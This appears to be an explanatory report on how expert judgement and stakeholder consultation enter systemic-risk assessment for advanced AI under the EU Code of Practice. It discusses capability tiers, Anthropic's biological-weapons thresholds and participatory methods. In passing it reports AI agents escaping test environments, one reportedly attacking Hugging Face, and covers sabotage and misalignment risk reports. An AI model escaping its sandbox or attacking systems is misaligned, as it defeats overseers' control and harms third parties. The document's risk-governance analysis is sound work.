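# Expert Elicitation and Stakeholder Consultation in Systemic Risk Scenarios for Advanced AI

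## Risk scenarios for advanced AI and where judgement enters them

Expert elicitation and stakeholder consultation use people's judgement to assess dangers on which data are scarce. Expert elicitation means obtaining specialists' judgements through a set procedure, usually along with how uncertain each specialist is. Stakeholder consultation means gathering the knowledge, concerns and values of people who may be harmed, or of their representatives. Both are now relevant to artificial intelligence because the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models (the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude) to assess how those models could cause large-scale harm. The Act's term for a company that develops such a model and places it on the market is "provider".

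The duty concerns "systemic risk", a risk specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Its effects can spread at scale and damage health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way of meeting the duty. The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues to lead the drafting and published their safety and security chapter in July 2025.

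### An example: ransomware against small firms

A risk scenario describes a path from a model's capability or behaviour to a concrete harm. Suppose criminals with little programming skill use an AI model to attack small firms with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and keeps them locked until the victim pays. They use the model to find weaknesses in the firms' remote-access tools, write convincing emails to bookkeepers, and repair the malware when an antivirus program blocks it. A dental practice finds its appointment book and patient files locked. The backup is locked too, because it was on the same network.

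The amount of harm of this kind in a year depends on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. A scenario broken into steps or factors like these, which people can estimate separately and then combine, is called a risk model. Here, multiplying the four factors gives the expected damage per year. An AI model could change any of these factors. For example, it might bring in attackers who previously lacked the skill, or let the same attackers each try ten times as often. The provider needs to know the model's uplift, which is the increase in success, output or damage from using the model, compared with a baseline without it.

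Records alone cannot supply the four numbers. Offenders hide, and several gangs may rent the same malware, so the names on ransom notes don't give a reliable count of attackers. Attempts blocked by spam filters are rarely recorded, so the success rate has no reliable denominator. Victims who pay quietly report nothing. Better record-keeping would help with some of this, but the provider has to finish its assessment before the model goes on the market, when few people outside the company have had a chance to misuse it. Past attacks give a baseline at best, and that baseline shifts as criminals start using other companies' models.

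Testing fills part of the gap. Evaluators can measure whether a model finds a software flaw or writes a working exploit, but they cannot measure in a laboratory how many people will want to use it for extortion. Samwald and colleagues nevertheless include the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the sources of systemic risk. The drafters also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the data, and they expect providers to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research, which requires judgement.

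### Three jobs for judgement

Judgement first enters when people decide which scenarios to consider. A technician who cleans up after ransomware attacks knows which tricks currently work. A dentist knows that the practice cannot treat patients without the X-rays on its server, a harm that a tally of ransom payments would omit. Omissions at this stage are hard to repair because later estimates cover only the scenarios on the list. In mid-July 2026, an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). A list limited to attacks by human criminals would not include that event.

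Estimating the probability and severity of the harm is a separate task. A risk estimate, whether in numbers or words, concerns matters of fact, such as how many gangs there will be and what share of their attempts will succeed. It can therefore be wrong, even if nobody ever collects the data that would show it. Specialists' knowledge should help with these estimates, but whether it does is an empirical question.

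People could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Some would think it fair for small firms to bear a given loss so that everyone can use a more capable model, and others would not. A criminologist has no more authority on this question than a baker whose shop an attack would close. Judging acceptability overlaps somewhat with estimation, because anyone who rates severity has to choose which harms to count. The ransom and the lost trade are easy to express in euros, but the patients' privacy is much harder. A panel that counts only financial losses has therefore made a value judgement, even if its estimate looks purely technical.

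The chapter follows roughly the same division. Commitment 2 covers identifying risks and writing scenarios, Commitment 3 covers analysing and estimating the risks, and Commitment 4 covers accepting them.

### The Code's legal status and scope

The Code is voluntary, but assessing and mitigating systemic risks is mandatory under Article 55 of the AI Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission calls the Code an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, agrees. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they demonstrated compliance in other ways. It lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

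Under the chapter's terms, adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm publication, likewise notes that it creates no legal presumption of conformity. A provider that does not sign the Code must show by other means that it meets Article 55.

Few companies fall under this part of the Act. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

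Every signatory has to examine four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for further systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health or democratic processes. The ransomware example belongs under cyber offence only because of its scale. The category covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors. A ransomware attack on one dental practice does not meet that description, but a model that let thousands of unskilled offenders carry out such attacks across Europe plausibly would, and deciding where the line falls between these cases already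 requires judgement.

### What signatories must do, in order

Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. A provider could cover cyber offence with one page on ransomware, or with forty scenarios that vary the target (hospitals or power grids) and the attacker (novices or professional gangs). METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework based largely on the chapter. An earlier METR template contains ready-made scenario wording for cyber offence, with a note that the Code does not prescribe it.

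The choice of scenarios affects later steps. Testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's capabilities as the misusers in the relevant scenario, so a scenario featuring amateurs sets a lower minimum standard for the test than one featuring a professional gang. The chapter calls this work "model elicitation", which is distinct from eliciting judgements from experts. Scenarios also help determine whether a provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one and so skip some steps, including independent external evaluation. One condition is that the provider foresees no materially different scenario for the new model, which is easier to meet if the provider thinks of few scenarios.

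Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather model-independent information, meaning information that is not tied to a particular model, "using methods such as" the eight it lists. The list begins with web searches and literature reviews, followed by market analyses, reviews of training data, historical incidents and forecasts of general trends. Point 7 is "expert interviews and/or panels". Point 8 covers lay interviews, surveys, community consultations and other participatory research into, for example, the effects of models on people, including vulnerable groups. Because the methods are examples, a provider that read the literature on ransomware and searched incident databases but consulted no one would not breach the wording of the measure, provided that the breadth and depth of its search were appropriate to the risk.

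Under Measure 3.3, signatories model risks using methods that are at least state of the art, building on their scenarios and the information they have gathered. The glossary describes modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. This is looser than a model that multiplies four factors, and a diagram of the attack with no numbers could qualify. Companies' modelling can take this form. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes Anthropic's threat modelling as a mapping of actors, attack pathways and harms.

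Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, using methods that are at least state of the art. Signatories can largely choose the format. One provider might report the ransomware risk as "moderate", another as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a third as a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. The measure's examples cover all three formats. Readers may not be able to tell from a single word, or from a numerical total, which of the four factors the provider thinks the model will change.

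**Acceptance (Measure 4.1).** For the four specified risks, signatories must define risk tiers, which they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be defined by model capabilities and may also include risk estimates. A provider could therefore commission a careful study of ransomware gangs and still base its decision mainly on whether the model can break into a test network unaided. The study would still be relevant, because signatories must take the whole analysis into account and add a safety margin. In setting that margin, they consider several uncertainties, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is the closest the chapter comes to requiring providers to check how good earlier judgements were.

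Before the model goes on the market, the provider documents its risk assessment in a Model Report (Measure 7.3) for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers. The report includes the results of the risk modelling, the estimates with a justification, and an explanation of assumptions about how people would use the model. The requirements for model tests are far more specific. The provider has to describe the tasks and the scoring and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but it has no similar duty to attach random samples of answers from an expert panel.

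### What the text leaves open

The chapter has no rule for choosing the members of a panel. It requires evaluation teams to have technical skill and knowledge of the field, with indicative qualifications such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days. The chapter sets no qualifications or minimum time for panels, and nothing prevents a provider from filling one with its own staff. It also has no rule for weighting the answers when one specialist expects fifty active gangs and another expects five thousand.

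Consultation has an even weaker connection to the result. In the recitals, signatories recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society", and one example of monitoring after release is frequent dialogue with affected stakeholders. If the dentists explain in such a dialogue what a week without patient files means, the provider must take the information into account, but no measure specifies whether it should raise the severity rating, add a scenario or alter the acceptance criteria. At the acceptance stage, the provider reports whether input from external actors informed its decision to proceed, and it may answer that none did.

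The requirements can also be read more strictly. Modelling and estimation methods must be at least state of the art, which the glossary places at the forefront of research and beyond accepted best practice. If research showed that structured elicitation gives better estimates than an internal discussion, a provider that relied on the discussion would find that choice harder to justify. Samwald and colleagues also want signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, and the Model Report must contain "any information relevant to understanding" the results, which may well include the make-up of a panel. This reading seems sound, but it depends on agreement about the best methods of gathering judgement and on a regulator that asks which methods were used.

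### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the power to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now, through the AI Office, request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, the Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU (Mondaq).

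The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which looks too late because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55. The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluation and monitoring models after release.

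Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received the August requests for information. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office was still analysing the answers to the August requests, and she said formal investigations were possible.

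Virkkunen said the Commission's August requests asked how companies use external experts, by which she meant experts who test models. None of these accounts mentions a question about how a provider arrives at a probability or whom it consults. The November questions come closer to this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they cover how the two companies changed their risk assessment after the incidents.

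The AI Office has limited staff for checking the answers. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Judgements are harder to verify than either. The Office can rerun a test if it has access to the model. To check a panel's estimate of ransomware damage, it would need the questions, the individual answers and the rule used to combine them, but the chapter does not expressly oblige any signatory to keep the individual answers.

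## The case for capability tiers and specialists' qualitative judgement

At most providers, staff, sometimes with invited specialists, write scenarios in which a model helps to cause a catastrophe, and work out which abilities the model would need. They then test for those abilities and tie safeguards to each risk tier. They don't ask a panel for the probability of catastrophe, so they have no such estimate to defend. In the ransomware example, a provider whose model passed the break-in test would add safeguards, such as filters that block requests for attack code, without settling how many gangs there are.

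Google DeepMind sets the tiers in its Frontier Safety Framework by first identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, and then the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs capability thresholds with the safeguards the company plans for each. None of the three frameworks sets a numerical probability of catastrophe as its limit.

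### Why providers prefer tests to probabilities

A provider can test a model on two hundred intrusion tasks before release, and an outsider with access can repeat the tests. Nobody can measure the probability that someone will release an engineered pathogen next year in this way, because such an event has no past frequency. A virologist who estimates that probability has to rely on intuition. The same virologist can more reliably answer questions closer to laboratory work, such as which step in making a pathogen most people who try it fail to complete, and whether a model's answer would get them past that step.

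Tiers also let a provider act while it is still unsure. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company's tests could not rule out that Opus 4 would give people trying to make biological weapons the uplift it was worried about. That uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to release the model under a stricter package of protections, called ASL-3.

Capability tiers also let companies commit in advance. CSET (2025), a policy institute at Georgetown University, points out that the EU Code lets providers choose how much risk they accept but requires them to define their criteria beforehand, so they cannot loosen those criteria just before a release. A company under commercial pressure could more easily persuade a panel to lower its estimate from 2 percent to 1 percent, since nobody could show that either figure was wrong.

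Older industries offer some support for capability tiers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five sectors combined fixed requirements, meant to exclude unacceptable events, with probabilistic assessment of the remaining risks. A rule that no model may pass a given tier without certain safeguards looks much like a fixed requirement.

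Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, nevertheless criticize the practice. They found that published risk estimates, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, largely stop at measuring capabilities. They regard a capability as a source of risk and a test score as an input to a risk model, whose output should be a likelihood and an amount of harm. Estimating these requires knowing how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm occurs. They also object that providers tend to quantify whatever they have a test for, whether or not it matters most in the scenario. OpenAI's framework makes this policy, because the company tracks a category of risk only if, among other conditions, it can measure the relevant capability.

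Defenders of tiers can answer that a provider cannot control the number of gangs but fully controls what it releases. That is a fair answer when safeguards impose little burden, but it helps less when a safeguard also blocks legitimate work, because the provider then has to know how much harm the safeguard prevents.

### How judgement enters: Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Expert judgement remains part of the process even without probabilities. Anthropic's 2026 decisions on chemical and biological weapons, for example, involved it from the writing of the scenarios to the final sign-off.

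Anthropic works with two scenarios. In one, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use an existing type of weapon. A model reaches the CB-1 tier if it could significantly help them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. In the other, a well-resourced team develops a new weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts the team would otherwise need to recruit.

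The CB-2 scenario relies on an assumption made earlier, during threat modelling, that scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons. If the main barrier were instead access to materials, or the small number of groups that want such a weapon, a model that replaced the expert would add less danger than the tier implies. Only specialists can say which barrier matters most, and they may disagree.

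Anthropic then had to set the threshold. The policy's footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, a pool of perhaps hundreds of world-class specialists, and harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. They also suggest comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. With this fixed baseline, a model doesn't look safer merely because competitors have released equally capable ones.

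Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) reports that the company has already revised its threshold for novel weapons once this year, in May, to track the threat more closely. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an automated record self-rated as medium confidence, says that the older wording focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification.

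The difference between assisting and substituting matters. In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. It also called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. If ConductAtlas has the older wording right, Mythos 5 might have met it. The revision may still be an improvement, since help from a model comes in degrees and replacing an expert is a more definite event. But a provider that can rewrite a threshold between releases is less firmly bound by it than the argument from advance commitment suggests.

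Designing the tests takes a different kind of judgement, because nobody can ethically check whether a model helps to build a new weapon by building one. Specialists have to pick harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied their release, covers both automated tests and tests run by people. The automated tests for CB-2 included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would package properly. Experts also have to judge how much success at these tasks reveals about a model's ability to help build weapons. Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a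 substantial underestimate was low.

The reading of the results decided the case of Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company treats it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its reasoning runs as follows:

- Across the tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.
- Anthropic had already judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, because of weaknesses that it considered disqualifying.
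- Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of those weaknesses.
- The weaknesses limit how far the model can stand in for scarce experts.

The finding for Opus 5.5 rests on the finding for Mythos 5.1, which the company held "with some uncertainty" three weeks earlier. That earlier finding seems to have depended mostly on exercises in which people, some of them experts, worked with the model and found it lacking in strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. No score can settle whether such faults disqualify a model. A biologist might reasonably think they do, because a team that follows bad advice wastes months. Another might reply that a team of recent PhDs can supply the strategy itself and use the model for everything else, so a model could be very dangerous and still fail to "substitute" for anyone.

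Anthropic has overruled a score in another field too. In a test of planning and running a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, and the decision shows that a score within a tier's range does not by itself put a model in that tier.

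The CB-2 finding did not fully determine the safeguards either. For a model at CB-2, the policy calls for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over an expanded set of uses. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but still gave it the "expanded biological safeguards" of its Fable models, which reduces the harm if that classification is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5, also treated as CB-1, received only the protections of the older Claude Opus 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, asked why Fable needed stronger biological filters if Opus 5 did not, given that Opus 5 looked slightly better on virology than Mythos 5. In its explanation, Anthropic again gave a qualitative judgement more weight than a score, saying that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and over-engineered its solutions.

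Sign-off is the last step. Anthropic's written procedure covers its Risk Reports, which assess all its deployed models every three to six months. In-house specialists assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the company "usually" seeks comments from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides.

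### When the tests stop discriminating

The case for tiers depends on tests that can distinguish models below a threshold from those above it, and Anthropic has begun to run out of such tests in at least one area. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Writing about Opus 5, thezvi complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated, meaning models score near the maximum, and that the company was going "on vibes".

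Anthropic has tried to make this threshold more concrete. It now counts as crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. For Opus 5.5, the company reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. That finding rests partly on measurement, but attributing a speed-up to AI rather than to extra staff or computing power again takes judgement.

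The company's other response in February was to write a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, whether or not they had crossed the threshold. This seems the better response to saturated tests, though it loses some of the appeal of tiers because a written argument is harder for an outsider to repeat than a test. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi similarly argues that a policy depends on trust if it relies on flexibility and a "strong argument" and the company can change it at any time.

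### What providers disclose about outside experts

External evaluators could provide some of that trust. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also engaged external evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that covers its duties under the EU Code. The company writes that their input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions.

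The details are clearest for AI research. METR tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with its own assessment that the risk was low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among the model's outside evaluators, without specifying which question each worked on. The system card's summary also describes outside findings on AI research as consistent with the company's conclusion. For CB-2, where expert opinion mattered most, the same summary names no outside biologist or chemist and reports no outside view on which weaknesses should disqualify a model. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 was more specific about biology in that it named SecureBio as an external evaluator.

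Providers have a good reason to withhold some of this. A list of the exact steps at which a model fails would show a weapons team where it needs human help, and Anthropic's policy allows redactions for public safety. But Anthropic could publish how many specialists it asked, what it asked them and how far they agreed, while revealing little that would help such a team.

The policy also provides for outside review of whole Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. The trust approves their selection, and they publish their comments. Review is required only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic judges that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Opus 5.5 has crossed it. A doubtful finding on biological weapons does not trigger a review, although the trust can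 ask for one.

### Are probabilities of catastrophe too unreliable to use?

Capability tiers rely on judgement, as numerical probabilities do. The most developed argument that numbers would be worse comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They ask what could give such a number authority.

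Forecasters can't estimate the probability of extinction caused by AI from past cases, because nothing sufficiently like it has happened. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk because it has a reference class, the accident records of similar drivers. There is also no accepted theory of how AI would cause extinction, comparable to the physics that lets astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasts therefore rest on personal judgement. People trust a good forecaster because of a track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on ordinary questions does not show skill at forecasting rare or unprecedented events.

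Some arithmetic shows how serious this last difficulty is. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent catastrophes a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 0.1 percent chance, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's estimates gave that outcome a probability of about 37 percent, and the second's gave it about 90 percent. The outcome therefore favours the second forecaster by odds of only about 2.5 to 1, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. A safeguard that takes effect when a model reaches a specified capability can meet that standard if its burden is small enough.

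One reply is that choosing a tier already assumes a probability. Suppose a provider values the harm of an engineered outbreak at €1 trillion, and a safeguard costing €50 million a year would halve the chance of one. On average, the safeguard pays for itself if the yearly chance without it exceeds 1 in 10,000. A provider that adds the safeguard at CB-1 but not below acts as though the chance passes that figure around that tier. It has made an estimate without writing it down, so nobody can question it.

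A defender of tiers can dispute the inference, because companies also act out of caution, habit or legal duty, and the implied probability changes with the assumptions. If the harm were €100 billion, for example, the implied probability would be 1 in 1,000. Leaving the probability unstated also avoids implying precision. Once a provider writes "1 in 10,000" in a Model Report, officials may compare it with other figures as if somebody had measured it, which they are less likely to do with "low".

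This rejoinder works against single figures, but less well against ranges, and verbal ratings also have problems. In July, Anthropic rated Opus 5's alignment risk, the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions, as "very low". By September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm of this kind from Mythos 5.1 as "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The change shows that verbal estimates can be revised in light of evidence, but a reader cannot tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

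Verbal estimates also have to be combined. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. It supports the claim with four lines of evidence, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Combining these into "very unlikely" requires a judgement about how independent the four lines are, since four arguments that share a flaw are little stronger than one. A numerical risk model also requires an assumption about independence, but its builders have to state it explicitly.

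Narayanan and Kapoor's argument was about extinction, and it is weaker for more familiar harms. It applies well to a new pathogen or a model that escapes human control, where a capability tier with a wide safety margin may be the best a provider can do. For ransomware, victims, insurance claims and police files already provide some evidence, though it is incomplete, and a provider that relies only on a tier leaves that evidence unused.

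## The case for consulting the people who would be affected

Much of what ransomware victims know never reaches an insurer or the police. Suppose an attack forces a dental practice to turn patients away for nine days. Its insurance claim lists the lost income, but the receptionist also remembers a man who was hospitalized with an untreated infection, and elderly patients who stopped booking online because they no longer trusted the practice's emails. An AI provider that wants to know how ransomware harms people can learn about these effects by asking her.

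### Why ask affected people?

The simplest argument for consultation is that affected people know of harms that specialists miss. CDT, a digital-rights organisation in Washington, made a version of this argument in its comments on draft US government guidance about the misuse of AI models (CDT, 2024). The guidance excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's tendency to state false things as fact). CDT objected that each of these probably plays a role in misuse, and that developers should involve a wider range of experts and stakeholders throughout a model's development. For example, a model that invents plausible accusations is useful to someone who wants to harass a neighbour, and victims of harassment are likely to think of this use before a malware analyst does.

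Fairness is another reason to consult small firms, which never agreed to bear the risk of more ransomware so that other people could have a better model. They would have a claim to be heard even if they told the provider nothing new. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a commentary by a Dutch organisation that contributed to the drafting of the Code, argues that commercial actors should not determine which risks to democracy and public safety are acceptable. The Code leaves the acceptance criteria to the provider, so legislators did not decide how much extra ransomware is too much when they passed the AI Act. This weakens any reply from a provider that the public has already had its say through those legislators.

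ALLAI goes further and holds that all systemic risks are inherently unacceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out any model with even a small chance of contributing to a large cyberattack, which probably means every model this part of the Act covers. More practically, ALLAI proposes that a provider should show what public benefit justifies releasing a model despite the risk.

The last argument is that severity depends partly on values. Suppose one attack costs 10,000 households €300 each, and another exposes the psychiatric records of 400 people. A malware specialist can estimate these figures, but that expertise does not help anyone decide which outcome is worse.

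Which of these arguments a provider accepts affects whom it should consult and when. To find overlooked harms, it needs a few well-placed people, and it can stop when further interviews produce nothing new. To weigh harms on society's behalf, it needs a roughly representative sample, because members of a single profession will tend to rate harms in their own field highly. Fairness requires consulting people while they can still affect the outcome, so a survey carried out after the release decision doesn't meet this requirement, even if its sample is good.

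### Methods of consultation

| Method | Who takes part | What they receive | What they produce | Use in a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and surveys | Selected victims, or a sample of the public | Questions, sometimes with a short description of the model | Accounts of past harm, or ratings of possible harms | Accounts add steps and consequences; ratings inform severity |
| Community workshops | People who share a trade, neighbourhood or condition | A draft scenario and a facilitator | Corrections, missing harms, disagreements | The provider rewrites the draft |
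| Scenario writing | Lay people, often online | A short briefing and a writing task | Stories about future harms or benefits | Analysts group the stories into themes, from which a provider can build a path to harm |
| Citizens' panels | People drawn by lot to resemble the population | Several days, briefings, and experts to question | Recommendations with reasons | Severity ratings and acceptance criteria |
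| Human rights impact assessment | Assessors, together with people whose rights are at stake | A description of the use and a list of rights | A list of threatened rights and the gravity of each threat | Adds harms to rights and rates them |

Samwald and colleagues require signatories to take model-independent information, including what they learn from consultations, into account when they compile their list of possible risks and to use it when they design their model tests.

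Human rights impact assessment is the most formal of these methods, and it starts from a list of rights where a security team would start from a list of attacks. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has a version for AI called HUDERIA. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024 as voluntary guidance. Assessors who follow it work through four stages, and return to them as the system changes:

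1. They analyse the context, including what the system is for and where people will use it, and decide how thorough the rest of the assessment should be.
2. They identify the groups that the system may affect, especially vulnerable ones, and choose how to involve them.
3. They rate each potential harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
4. They draw up a plan to prevent or reduce the harms.

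Scale means how serious the harm is for each person, and scope means how many people it reaches. Reversibility helps compare the two attacks, because a bank can refund €300 but nobody can make a disclosed psychiatric diagnosis private again. The Code also lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk, so a provider could use HUDERIA's third stage in its severity estimates with little adaptation.

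The first stage is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. HUDERIA suits an AI system with a known use, such as software that screens benefit claims, where assessors can find the claimants and talk to them. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) describes the difficulties of assessing the risks of general-purpose models: the technology has no clearly defined purpose, people use it in very different ways, it is unclear whose values should guide the assessment, and citizens are hard to involve. A provider could apply HUDERIA to one scenario at a time, such as a chatbot that helps people choose health insurance, but somebody would still have to choose the scenarios.

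### Scenario writing and public ranking in practice

Kieslich and colleagues asked 106 US citizens to write short fictional stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society, for better or worse. The participants then explained why these effects mattered and how they related to their own values. These explanations are useful for judging severity, because two people can imagine the same event and mind it for different reasons.

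For *Anticipating impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger collected scenarios about generative AI in the news from 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators living in EU countries. They sorted the scenarios into themes, recorded who caused each harm and who might prevent it, and asked participants what they thought of the transparency rules in the draft AI Act. The three groups differed in the impacts they expected. A provider that asked only its own developers would therefore have missed some of the other groups' fears, though the difference does not show that those fears were well founded.

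A story needs more work before it can serve as a risk scenario. A journalist might write about a local paper that replaces its court reporter with a model. The model confuses two men with the same name, other sites copy the article, and the wrong man loses his job. An analyst could classify this as a false accusation that spreads. The provider would then have to work out which weakness in the model caused the mistake and estimate, without figures from the story, how many papers might use the model this way and how often such mistakes would go uncorrected.

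In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) have since proposed scenario writing to complement existing methods of systemic risk assessment, with a guidebook for policymakers and researchers. The two earlier studies were academic exercises, and no provider appears to have publicly said that either led it to change a risk scenario.

A provider was more closely involved in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, for which the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public which AI risks mattered most to them. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", and the report includes its response. The report also lists the most and least popular statements and gives an average priority score for each type of concern. Its recommendations include sharing data on how people actually use AI and giving the public more forums for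 input.

A ranking of this kind can help a provider decide which risks to write scenarios for first. It is much less useful for writing the scenarios themselves, because a statement that AI should not deceive people does not describe how a model could cause harm. If the ranking differs from the specialists' ranking, the provider also has to decide how much weight to give each. OpenAI does not appear to have said that the exercise changed any risk scenario.

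### Worked case: scenarios for harmful manipulation

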